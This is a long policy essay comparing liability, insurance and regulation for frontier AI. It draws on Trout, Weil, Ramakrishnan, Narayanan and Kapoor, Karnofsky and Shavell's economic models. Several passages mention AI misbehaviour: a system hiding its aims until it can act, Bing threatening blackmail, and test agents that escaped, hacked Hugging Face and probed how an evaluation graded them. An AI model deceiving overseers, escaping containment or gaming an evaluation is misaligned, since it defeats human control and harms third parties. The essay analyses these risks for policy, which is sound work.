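American nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a rare disaster. The Price-Anderson Act requires operators to buy insurance and caps their liability, leaving the public to bear much of any loss above the cap. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers. They would be strictly liable for what Trout calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be capped and exclusive, meaning that victims could not sue other firms in the supply chain.

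Trout argues that because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, a liability cap set well above that level, with compulsory insurance to match, would leave developers facing more liability than they do now. Without a cap, he thinks, insurance premiums would be prohibitive. He also suspects that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make companies build less AI without making them more careful.

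Trout expects insurers to do some of regulators' work. In most markets, competition discourages insurers from doing so. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and one that makes strict demands may lose customers. But in nuclear power, the risk of an accident was so large that insurers had to pool their money, and a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, came to provide all the third-party cover. It sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with policyholders. A separate insurer, owned jointly by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

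This history is encouraging, but it does not show what insurers could do alone, because they worked alongside a federal agency that could shut a plant down. The institute drew some of its influence from its ability to alert that agency. Trout himself says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. He would leave strictly uninsurable losses to the government, as insurer of last resort.

Weil objects to the Price-Anderson model because a cap relieves developers of liability for the risks that worry him most. He argues that the model makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. He also thinks the strict regulations that accompanied it almost entirely stifled nuclear power. The United States could at least rely on rules for nuclear power, because engineers knew how to make reactors safe. For AI, he writes, no rules would ensure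 safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models beyond a certain level of capability.

People who want such a ban would agree with that last remark but draw the opposite conclusion. They would say that if no known method can make a very capable system safe, nobody should be free to build one just because they are willing to pay for the risk. Weil can reply that under his scheme a developer would hold back whenever the expected harm exceeded the benefit. But that reply depends on how accurate the estimates of harm are, and it assumes that the developer will actually have to pay.

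### The limits Weil concedes

Near-miss damages work only if a revealing accident happens before a catastrophe. If developers and their insurers are confident that none will, they may rationally take more risk of catastrophe than society would want. Weil's own clinical trial example illustrates the problem, because a system that hid its aims until it could act on larger ambitions would not cause the accident that leads to a lawsuit. The cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might also do little to prevent large ones. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but says that if near misses proved unlikely, governments might need to approve models in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

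Another difficulty is enforcing liability against foreign developers. An American court can order a company abroad to pay for harm it causes in the United States, but may be unable to collect if the company has few American assets. Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability laws. Weil suggests that the United States and China could agree to enforce each other's judgments, but accepts that this may not be feasible.

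Liability would also be much less effective if governments took over the most powerful systems. Sovereign immunity generally protects governments from lawsuits, and even where they waive it, officials tend to respond more to political than financial pressure. Weil notes that nationalisation would weaken most forms of regulation as well.

The law does not compensate some harms. No individual could sue over election interference or the spread of misinformation, and courts also refuse claims when the chain of causes is too indirect. Suppose Meta publishes a model and Chinese companies learn enough from it to catch up with OpenAI. In response, OpenAI rushes out a system that injures someone. Meta's decision made the injury more likely, but no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil accepts that some direct regulation of openly published models may be justified for this reason. He also sees a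 role for security rules, backed by government help, because a company may be unable to keep out a foreign state's hackers even if it expects to pay heavily for a breach. He would also subsidize safety research that benefits every developer, since no single company has enough reason to fund it.

### Mending negligence instead

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, thinks Weil has given up on negligence too soon. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), he argues that courts should keep negligence as their main standard for AI but change it in two ways.

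Ramakrishnan would first widen the duty of care. Negligence law usually protects people from physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot engages them in sexual conversation may not have one either. He wants developers to owe a duty to take care that their models do not behave in ways that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did the same.

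His other reform would make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family can probably find evidence that the developer was negligent, but the search costs money and the uncertainty lowers the settlement they can get. Under a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, a jury could infer negligence from the chatbot's conduct alone. Courts already allow this inference for the kinds of accidents that normally happen only when someone has been careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. This resembles the Rhode Island bill, except that a developer that persuaded the jury of its care would owe nothing.

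Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because AI benefits people who never pay for it. A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals break into computers and help defenders fix the flaws. A strictly liable developer would pay for the break-ins but could not charge everyone who was safer because of the fixes, so it might withhold a useful model. Weil responds to this kind of worry by proposing that governments reward the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. That would work if officials knew which benefits to reward, but Weil himself doubts that they know enough about AI to write good rules.

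A company's limited wealth also affects the comparison between strict liability and negligence. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the company would then survive. Weil's near-miss damages are meant to restore the incentive that strict liability lacks here. A jury that accepted these figures would award $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. Without such damages, Ramakrishnan's argument is strong.

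The two also disagree about what negligence already covers. Weil argues that if nobody knows how to prevent a dangerous behavior, a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all can be negligent. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers in the cases he reviewed had all argued that they took reasonable precautions. This suggests that their lawyers don't expect the other defense to succeed, but no court has yet ruled on the release of a frontier model that its developer knew it could not make safe.

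Although Ramakrishnan is confident in negligence, he concludes that liability cannot be the main protection against the most serious risks. When a company investigates the dangers of its own model, it creates evidence that a plaintiff can use to show it knew about them, which may lead to punitive damages. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore discourage the research society most needs, and few others can do that research because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Strict liability only reduces the problem, because evidence of recklessness still increases what a jury may award.

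Legislators could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm and disclose it, or that fail to hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas deserve study but doubts they would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks under independent supervision. In a 2024 newspaper article, he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but in 2026 he wrote that these capabilities were now emerging.

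### Liability as a supplement

Weil's 2024 article responded to one that Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung had published three months earlier. The three agreed that liability could influence developers and fill the gap until regulation arrived. If forced to choose, though, they would probably take regulation, because it can require precautions against harms that are too large for a company to pay for or that nobody can sue over. It can also bind a company that wrongly believes its model is safe.

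Van der Merwe and colleagues wanted to keep liability even after good regulations were in place. Judges spread across many states are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, which partly addresses Senator Hawley's worry about regulators. Courts can also consider new facts case by case while an agency is still updating its rules. Liability and regulation can reinforce each other, because courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. Obeying the rule helps a company's defense but does not guarantee success, so the company still has an incentive to do more than the minimum. For this reason, van der Merwe and colleagues were wary of laws that would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed a set of standards.

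Weil disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Weil would accept rules for security and perhaps for open models, and they would accept some form of compulsory insurance. The two sides differ most over catastrophes that no company could pay for. Weil expects damages for near misses to deter these, while van der Merwe and colleagues would rely on rules.

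### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, two prominent investors and a newspaper columnist favored liability over regulation. AI companies had been warning of catastrophe while asking for new laws. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Zephyr Teachout said the companies wanted their own regulator, immunity from laws against collusion, and federal legislation to override the states. On 17 September, Hawley objected to rewarding them with an antitrust exemption and proposed making them liable for what their bots did. Marcus notes that by then Hawley firmly supported both liability and regulation.

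According to Marcus, Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir, attacked regulation in an interview and argued that companies should be liable for the damage they cause, and David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, shared the interview online. Marcus agreed about liability but replied that choosing between liability and regulation was a false choice, since "in aviation, we have both" and need both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, made the same point about cars, drugs and financial services. Those industries, she wrote, combine government standards with verification, incident reporting and investigation, and liability for both violations and harms. The investor Mark Cuban asked Sacks whom he would trust to write new liability laws for AI or adapt the old ones. Weil's own call for early legislation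 raises the same difficulty, because a legislature that cannot pass a safety standard may also fail to pass a liability statute.

Aviation shows that liability and preventive regulation can coexist, and that airlines and aircraft makers can prosper under both. The example is less informative about loss of control, because investigators learned much of what they know about safe flight from crashes whose damage was limited.

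Ten days later, the columnist Andy Kessler took the opposite side in the Wall Street Journal. His column, *The Real AI Fear* (Kessler, 2026), ran under a subheading that called liability "much more effective than regulation". His evidence came from the car industry. BMW and Mercedes had received approval in Germany for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but in 2026 both companies paused them in favor of systems that require the driver to stay alert. They cited costs, but Kessler is convinced the real reason was liability, since a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in the first kind of car and the driver in the second.

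If he is right about the companies' motives, which they have not confirmed, the case is good evidence that the fear of paying damages can keep a product off the market before it hurts anyone. It is weaker evidence against regulation, because the carmakers needed official approval before they could sell the systems. BMW and Mercedes also had reason to take the full threat of liability seriously, because they can afford to pay for a car crash.

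## The case for waiting for evidence

People who favor liability and people who favor early rules mostly agree that a lasting loss of control is likely enough for lawmakers to plan around. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are not convinced. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform society. They expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely, but base their case on what has to happen before a capable system becomes dangerous.

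### Capability is not yet power

An AI system cannot take control of anything until it has power, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can decide how much power to give it. They would therefore concentrate on withholding power. Many safety researchers focus instead on giving the system the right goals, because they assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time to correct problems with AI as they appear. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Someone has to turn a new ability into a product, users have to learn what it is good for, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each step gives people a chance to notice a problem and correct it.

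Systems that take orders too literally should fail while the stakes are small. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it long before anyone trusted such a machine with a factory.

A deceptive system might behave well in these small trials and cause harm only later. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception. Businesses that deploy the model can set limits that work regardless of its goals. A bank might let an AI agent pay bills but give it no access to customer records, and freeze its account if it spends more than $10,000 in a day.

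Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was set to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. They conclude that carelessness cost these companies the market. But regulators could take away Cruise's licence only because Cruise had needed one, so the example supports setting rules beforehand at least as well as relying on the market. It also comes from an industry whose accidents hurt a few people at a time and are easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently. Researchers still argue about which harms the platforms caused, companies had little reason to be careful, and regulators were slow to act.

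### Why testing a model may not show whether it is safe

A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might use AI to scan social media, choose a target and write a persuasive email. None of these tasks is harmful in itself, and the model writing the email has no information showing whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argued in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that nobody can build a model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can build such a computer. Email filters and secure browsers do more good because they stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

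They would rely on the same defenses against a system that acts against its developer's wishes. If a power company has secured its network against human intruders, a rogue agent will also find it harder to break in.

This is a difficulty for any licensing scheme that tests models in isolation. A model that is harmless when it can only answer questions may be dangerous when it can run commands on a power company's computers, and a regulator cannot foresee every use. However, their argument assumes that people choose the setting and the model stays in it. An agent that is good at finding security flaws may be able to gain access that nobody meant it to have.

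### Preparing for shocks instead of preventing one

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and use an asteroid to explain the term. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They didn't know whether it was on course to hit, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with an analyst's 10% estimate for nuclear war within a decade, where more observation would do little to resolve the uncertainty. They think AI takeover is like the asteroid, since research may yet show that the true risk is zero.

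Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probabilities that others assign to AI catastrophe. An insurer can price car insurance from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no record of past cases and no precise model. Their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they would not accept Christiano's "coin flip" as a justification for restrictions.

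The asteroid comparison is a good argument for research but a weaker one for waiting. Astronomers could measure YR4's path without affecting it, and the asteroid wasn't getting larger in the meantime, whereas AI companies are building more capable systems while researchers study the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience instead of trying to prevent one speculative event. Resilience, a term they take from the scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, means preparing so that society can absorb a shock and keep working. They recommend early warning systems, duties to report harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who want to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. These measures would be useful even if the two are wrong about AI. They also favor openly published models and competition among AI companies, though they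 admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

In May 2026 they defended this approach against the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives several historical examples. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online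 banking and shopping.

Encryption is good evidence that a frightened government may restrict a technology that people later need for their safety, but it is less useful on loss of control because an encryption program does not evade its user's control. Computer worms are a closer comparison because they spread without anyone directing them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people dealt with worms by improving software and paying researchers to report flaws, not by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders recovered because they still controlled the computers after each attack. Resilience therefore offers little protection against a loss of control that people cannot reverse, unless smaller failures come first and people act on them.

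Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could restrict powerful AI to a few actors. Controls on nuclear weapons work, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, since the methods are widely known and openly available models are only months behind the best. But Sastry and colleagues thought specialised chips could be that equivalent. Both may be right, since controlling chips might delay the first company to train a dangerous system but not the many that could follow more cheaply.

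Resilience also requires a lot of government action. Agencies would have to fund computer security for schools, hospitals and power grids, and quickly share warnings with the people who run them. Narayanan and Kapoor say the US record on this has been underwhelming. Waiting for evidence is riskier if the preparations that are supposed to make it safe do not happen.

### Writing today's guesses into law

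Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks legislators know too little about AI to write lasting rules. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), he urged Congress to adopt a "learning period" moratorium on new AI regulation. In the meantime, he would rely on existing law and voluntary standards. In a study of existential risk, the R Street Institute (2023) argued that professional bodies and other private groups have an essential role in identifying the dangers of algorithms. In July 2025, the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

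A law has to define what it covers, and that definition can stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk". The label would cover both a system that rejects claims and one that only reads scanned forms. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed a 2024 California bill that identified models partly by the computing power used to train them. Such a law would miss equally dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power, and it might still burden large models that had turned out to be harmless.

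Thierer's favorite recent example is Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed it before it took effect. In Reason, he called it a cautionary tale for the nation. The episode shows that a legislature can act before it has worked out the details, but also that legislators can change a bad rule before it does much damage. The law also dealt with discrimination, not systems that escape control.

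Opponents of early rules also cite the internet. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* attributes the internet's success partly to light regulation and to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. That is a reasonable explanation of the industry's fast growth, but the example also suggests that mistakes may be hard to correct later. Section 230 is still in force after three decades, despite years of complaints from both parties. By the time people understand a technology's harms, the technology may be too well established to change easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

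Guesses about when to act can also be too late. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recall that some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 as less prevalent than the flu. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. People who wait for a fast-growing problem to become obvious may have little time left to respond.

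Ball still supported some government action. In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about how fast AI will progress, proposed requiring frontier developers to disclose important new capabilities, publish their safety arguments and protect whistleblowers. Such rules rely on fewer guesses because they require companies to report what they find without dictating how to build a model. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which those rules would cover, and is building a team there to shape its policy on frontier AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

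### Who gains from regulation, and what it costs

An early rule might also do harm by protecting the companies it is supposed to restrain. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to favor small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. AI regulation looks vulnerable to this because a regulator would need experts, most of whom work for a few companies. Those companies could suggest requirements that they already meet but a new rival could not afford.

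In his testimony to the September 2025 House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer urged Congress to keep European-style regulation out of the United States and quoted another critic's remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, provides some evidence for this. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They mostly dropped small suppliers, so the market became more concentrated, although the overall effect had faded by the end of the year. That law applied to millions of businesses. Rules that covered only the developers of the most powerful models would impose few direct costs on small firms, but the regulator would deal with only a handful of companies, which might make it easier for them to capture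 it.

Some critics go further and say that AI companies talk about extinction to win such rules. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. He also notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. These points answer the charge of bad faith well, but they do not rule out capture, because a sincere executive can still lobby for rules that suit the company.

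Governments might also abuse the power to halt AI development. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that these controls had become a "de facto kill switch" with serious due process problems. This supports the fear that officials will use whatever power they have. But the officials used a trade law, and no AI statute specified what evidence they needed or how the company could appeal. A well-written licensing law could have set those limits.

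The critics' last objection is that acting early could forfeit some of AI's benefits, and their usual example is nuclear power. *Radical Optionality* acknowledges that calls to prevent speculative AI risks can resemble earlier calls to overregulate nuclear energy. Countries that gave up reactors often burned more coal, and the resulting air pollution kills people every year. Narayanan and Kapoor, though, attribute much of nuclear power's trouble to a public backlash over safety. If they are right, the industry might have done better by preventing more accidents early on.

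Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks people worry far too much about losing AI's benefits. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares them to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that society could restart AI development after a pause but might not recover from a disaster. Her comparison assumes that AI is already an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe it is, and they also expect some restrictions to make AI more dangerous by concentrating it in fewer hands.

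### Who has to produce the evidence

Most people agree that policy should be based on evidence, but they disagree about how much a government needs before it acts. A Lawfare commentary warned that policymakers were rushing ahead. It approved of an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained that "some of the least sensible voices" had once dominated the debate and demanded extreme measures without evidence to justify them. On this view, legislators should restrict AI only after researchers have demonstrated harm, or at least a clear route to it.

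The AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such arguments in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is indispensable but pointed out that someone has to collect it, and much of the relevant evidence about frontier models is inside companies that may have no duty to look for dangers or report them. If legislators demand proof before they require disclosure, the proof may never appear. The researchers compared this with how tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. They proposed 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

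The tobacco comparison shows how an industry can exploit a high standard of proof, but it doesn't show that AI is as dangerous as cigarettes. By the 1960s, researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking killed people. Nobody has comparable evidence about a lasting loss of control over AI, and nobody could collect it by counting victims, as researchers did with smoking.

Events in 2026 support Casper and colleagues' main point. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) report that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not reveal until five days later that the attack came from agents it had been testing internally, some built on an unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena conclude that governments need stronger rules for sharing such information.

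The EU already has a reporting duty, but its scope depends on how one interprets a single definition. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May involving RubyGems, a software repository, perhaps partly because it was unclear whether the duty applied. Thierer could fairly cite this as a law whose wording did not anticipate the facts. The uncertainty may also have kept evidence from regulators. Both problems are reasons for a broader and clearer reporting rule, which would cost companies little compared with a ban.

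Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, because *AI as Normal Technology* also calls for "evidence-seeking policies", including better monitoring of AI failures. The two camps are therefore much closer on disclosure than their rhetoric suggests. They still disagree about what a government should do if the evidence remains ambiguous.

### Agreeing on the trigger now

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way around some of this disagreement in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government decides now which capability would be too dangerous without certain protections. If a model reaches that capability, the developer must delay deployment or further development until those protections are in place. Karnofsky's main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer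 would need to stop terrorists from misusing it and thieves from copying it.

A developer could make a similar commitment for loss of control, covering any model able to break out of its test environment and copy itself to outside computers. The developer would agree to run such a model only on isolated machines, under constant monitoring, and to stop if it could not do this securely. Someone who thinks no model will ever reach this threshold gives up little by agreeing, while someone who expects it next year gets a promise of action without first having to win the argument about probabilities.

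The proposal requires only evidence of a dangerous ability, which makes it much better suited to irreversible harm than a rule that waits until people have been hurt. It still needs a test that a capable system cannot fool. Cohen and colleagues doubted anyone could design one, so a developer might have to act once it could no longer rule the ability out. The test must also come early enough to cover internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

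Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments as a way to try out rules that governments might later enforce. But a company under pressure from rivals can rewrite a voluntary commitment just when it becomes hard to keep. Bengio and colleagues proposed automatic requirements that would turn the same idea into law. Narayanan and Kapoor support part of it, since they want governments to be ready to change course. They are also developing their own early warning system for capable agents, but they have not said what a government must do when it receives a warning.

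### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The attack on Hugging Face led Narayanan and Kapoor to revise their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they write that hundreds of OpenAI agents had gained internet access and hacked the site to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

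These admissions considerably weaken their argument from deployment. A year earlier, they had argued that there would be time to correct mistakes because risks arise when people deploy AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for customers to adopt a product or for companies to reorganise their work.

Kapoor and Narayanan still do not regard rogue agents as inherently catastrophic. They see the incidents mainly as security failures that known methods would have prevented, and note that the agents did little serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. They think this supports their prediction that dangerous behavior will become apparent before it is disastrous. It is some evidence, but it comes only from agents that people caught. They now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they call for urgent investment in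 controlling agents and for standards on how AI companies are run. If governments made them compulsory, those standards would be rules set before harm occurs, and they could apply before a model is released.

Others have moved toward earlier action or were already asking for it. By September, Amodei, who had criticised demands for extreme measures without evidence, was calling on companies to "pace the frontier". Krueger had gone further before the July incident. In *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), published in Fortune in March, he wrote that few people worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail and hack a philosopher in 2023, because it could not carry out the threat, but that AI agents now could. Krueger now runs a campaign group that wants to end the race to replace humanity. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Common Dreams reported that he refused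 to praise the company for its openness and said he would celebrate when it stopped putting his life at risk.

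## Can the threat of payment deter a harm too large to pay for?

Weil expects companies to take more care if they know they will have to pay for the harm they cause, and Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability may work well for harms like a wiped database, but it is a much weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. Steven Shavell, whose model explained why the quarry buys blasting mats, worked out how much weaker in a series of papers in the 1980s.

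### Liability and regulation in one model

The quarry example assumed that the company could pay for any damage it did and that its neighbours would certainly sue. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) drops both assumptions. The social goal is still to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. But a company with assets *y* cannot pay more than *y*, and it faces a lawsuit only with probability *q*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

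If *q* is 1 and the company can pay for the whole harm, the two expressions are the same and the company takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. Once the possible harm exceeds its assets, a larger harm gives it no more reason to take care, so a company worth $1 billion will take the same care whether it might do $2 billion or $2 trillion of damage.

Regulation in this model is a minimum level of care that every company must meet before it can operate. It works even on companies that could not pay for the harm they cause and on companies that nobody would sue. But the regulator knows only the range of harms across companies, not how much harm a particular company could cause. It has to set one standard to suit the average, so the safest companies spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little.

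In Shavell's numerical example, each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and each extra dollar spent on care reduces the chance of an accident by about a tenth. Without liability, the best regulatory standard would require every party to spend $86.12 on care. If parties have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone does better than that standard, but combining the two does better still. The regulator can then lower the standard to $70, because the threat of a lawsuit leads all but the least dangerous parties to spend more than that. If assets are only $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%, the threat is too weak to make anyone spend more than $86.12, so liability adds nothing and regulation alone is best.

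These differences of a few dollars can greatly change the chance of an accident. A party that could do $100,000 of harm should spend about $92, but in the weakest case liability would lead it to spend about $80, which makes an accident more than three times as likely.

Liability alone is best if a lawsuit is certain and the parties could pay for the worst harm. Shavell extended the model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties do not. There, liability alone can also be best if the parties overestimate the danger, because they then take more than enough care without a standard. If they underestimate the danger, the case for a standard becomes stronger.

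In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) listed four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Cost usually favors liability, since courts are needed only after harm occurs. Shavell thought existing law roughly followed these principles. Liability covers someone who cuts down a tree in his backyard. He knows better than any agency whether it might hit the neighbor's garage, he can probably pay for the damage, and it will be clear who caused it. By contrast, governments regulate dams, nuclear plants and cancer-causing chemicals, whose harm may exceed the owner's assets or be hard to trace.

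Frontier AI resembles both cases. The worst harm could be far larger than a dam collapse, which favors regulation, but the companies hold most of the knowledge, as the man does about his tree, which favors liability. We can't use Shavell's framework to choose between the two without some idea of how badly the threat of payment fails and how little regulators know.

### When the company cannot pay

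Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that judgment-proof defendants, who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, take too little care, and may take none if they have very few assets. They also take up activities they should have avoided altogether. Shavell imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, only because it could never lose more than the $100 million.

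A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause also has little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise have borne. Companies seem to behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage, including one on drilling, and notes that compulsory insurance can help.

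This example applies the model to AI with invented numbers. Suppose a frontier developer's next system carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $10 billion would halve that risk. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, so society would gain $50 billion by spending $10 billion.

The developer has $500 billion in assets and is certain to be sued. Without the precaution, it faces a 1% chance of losing the full $500 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion. The precaution would reduce this to $2.5 billion. The developer declines because it would be spending $10 billion to save $2.5 billion. If the catastrophe left no court able to enforce a judgment, *q* would be zero and the precaution would save the developer nothing.

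Liability still does some good in the first case, because the developer would buy any equally effective precaution that cost less than $2.5 billion. It would need $2 trillion at stake before it bought the $10 billion one. A negligence rule does somewhat better than strict liability, as Shavell found in 1986, because a company that takes due care escapes liability altogether instead of merely making it less likely. If a court would regard the precaution as reasonable care, buying it would save the developer the whole $5 billion in expected liability. That is still less than the precaution costs, but a developer with $1 trillion in assets would have enough at stake to buy it.

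Legislators could let only companies with enough assets build such systems. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can keep out parties with too little to lose, but also exclude some whose activities would be worthwhile. Here the requirement would be $2 trillion under strict liability, which would effectively ban all but the very largest companies. The requirement would not help if there were no court to collect the money.

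### Making a near miss pay for a catastrophe

Weil's damages for near misses would make a company pay while it still existed and a court could still enforce the judgment. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) had already argued in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A company that caused a lasting loss of control would almost certainly escape liability.

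In the illustration, the expected catastrophic loss is $100 billion. Let π be the probability that a near miss involving the system reaches judgment before any catastrophe. For the company to expect to pay $100 billion, the court must award $100 billion/π. The award is $200 billion if π is 50%, and $1 trillion, twice what the company has, if π is 10%. The company can pay in full only if π is at least 20%.

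The precaution would halve the expected loss and therefore the award. The table shows how much a company with $500 billion would save on average by buying the precaution, assuming it does not change π.

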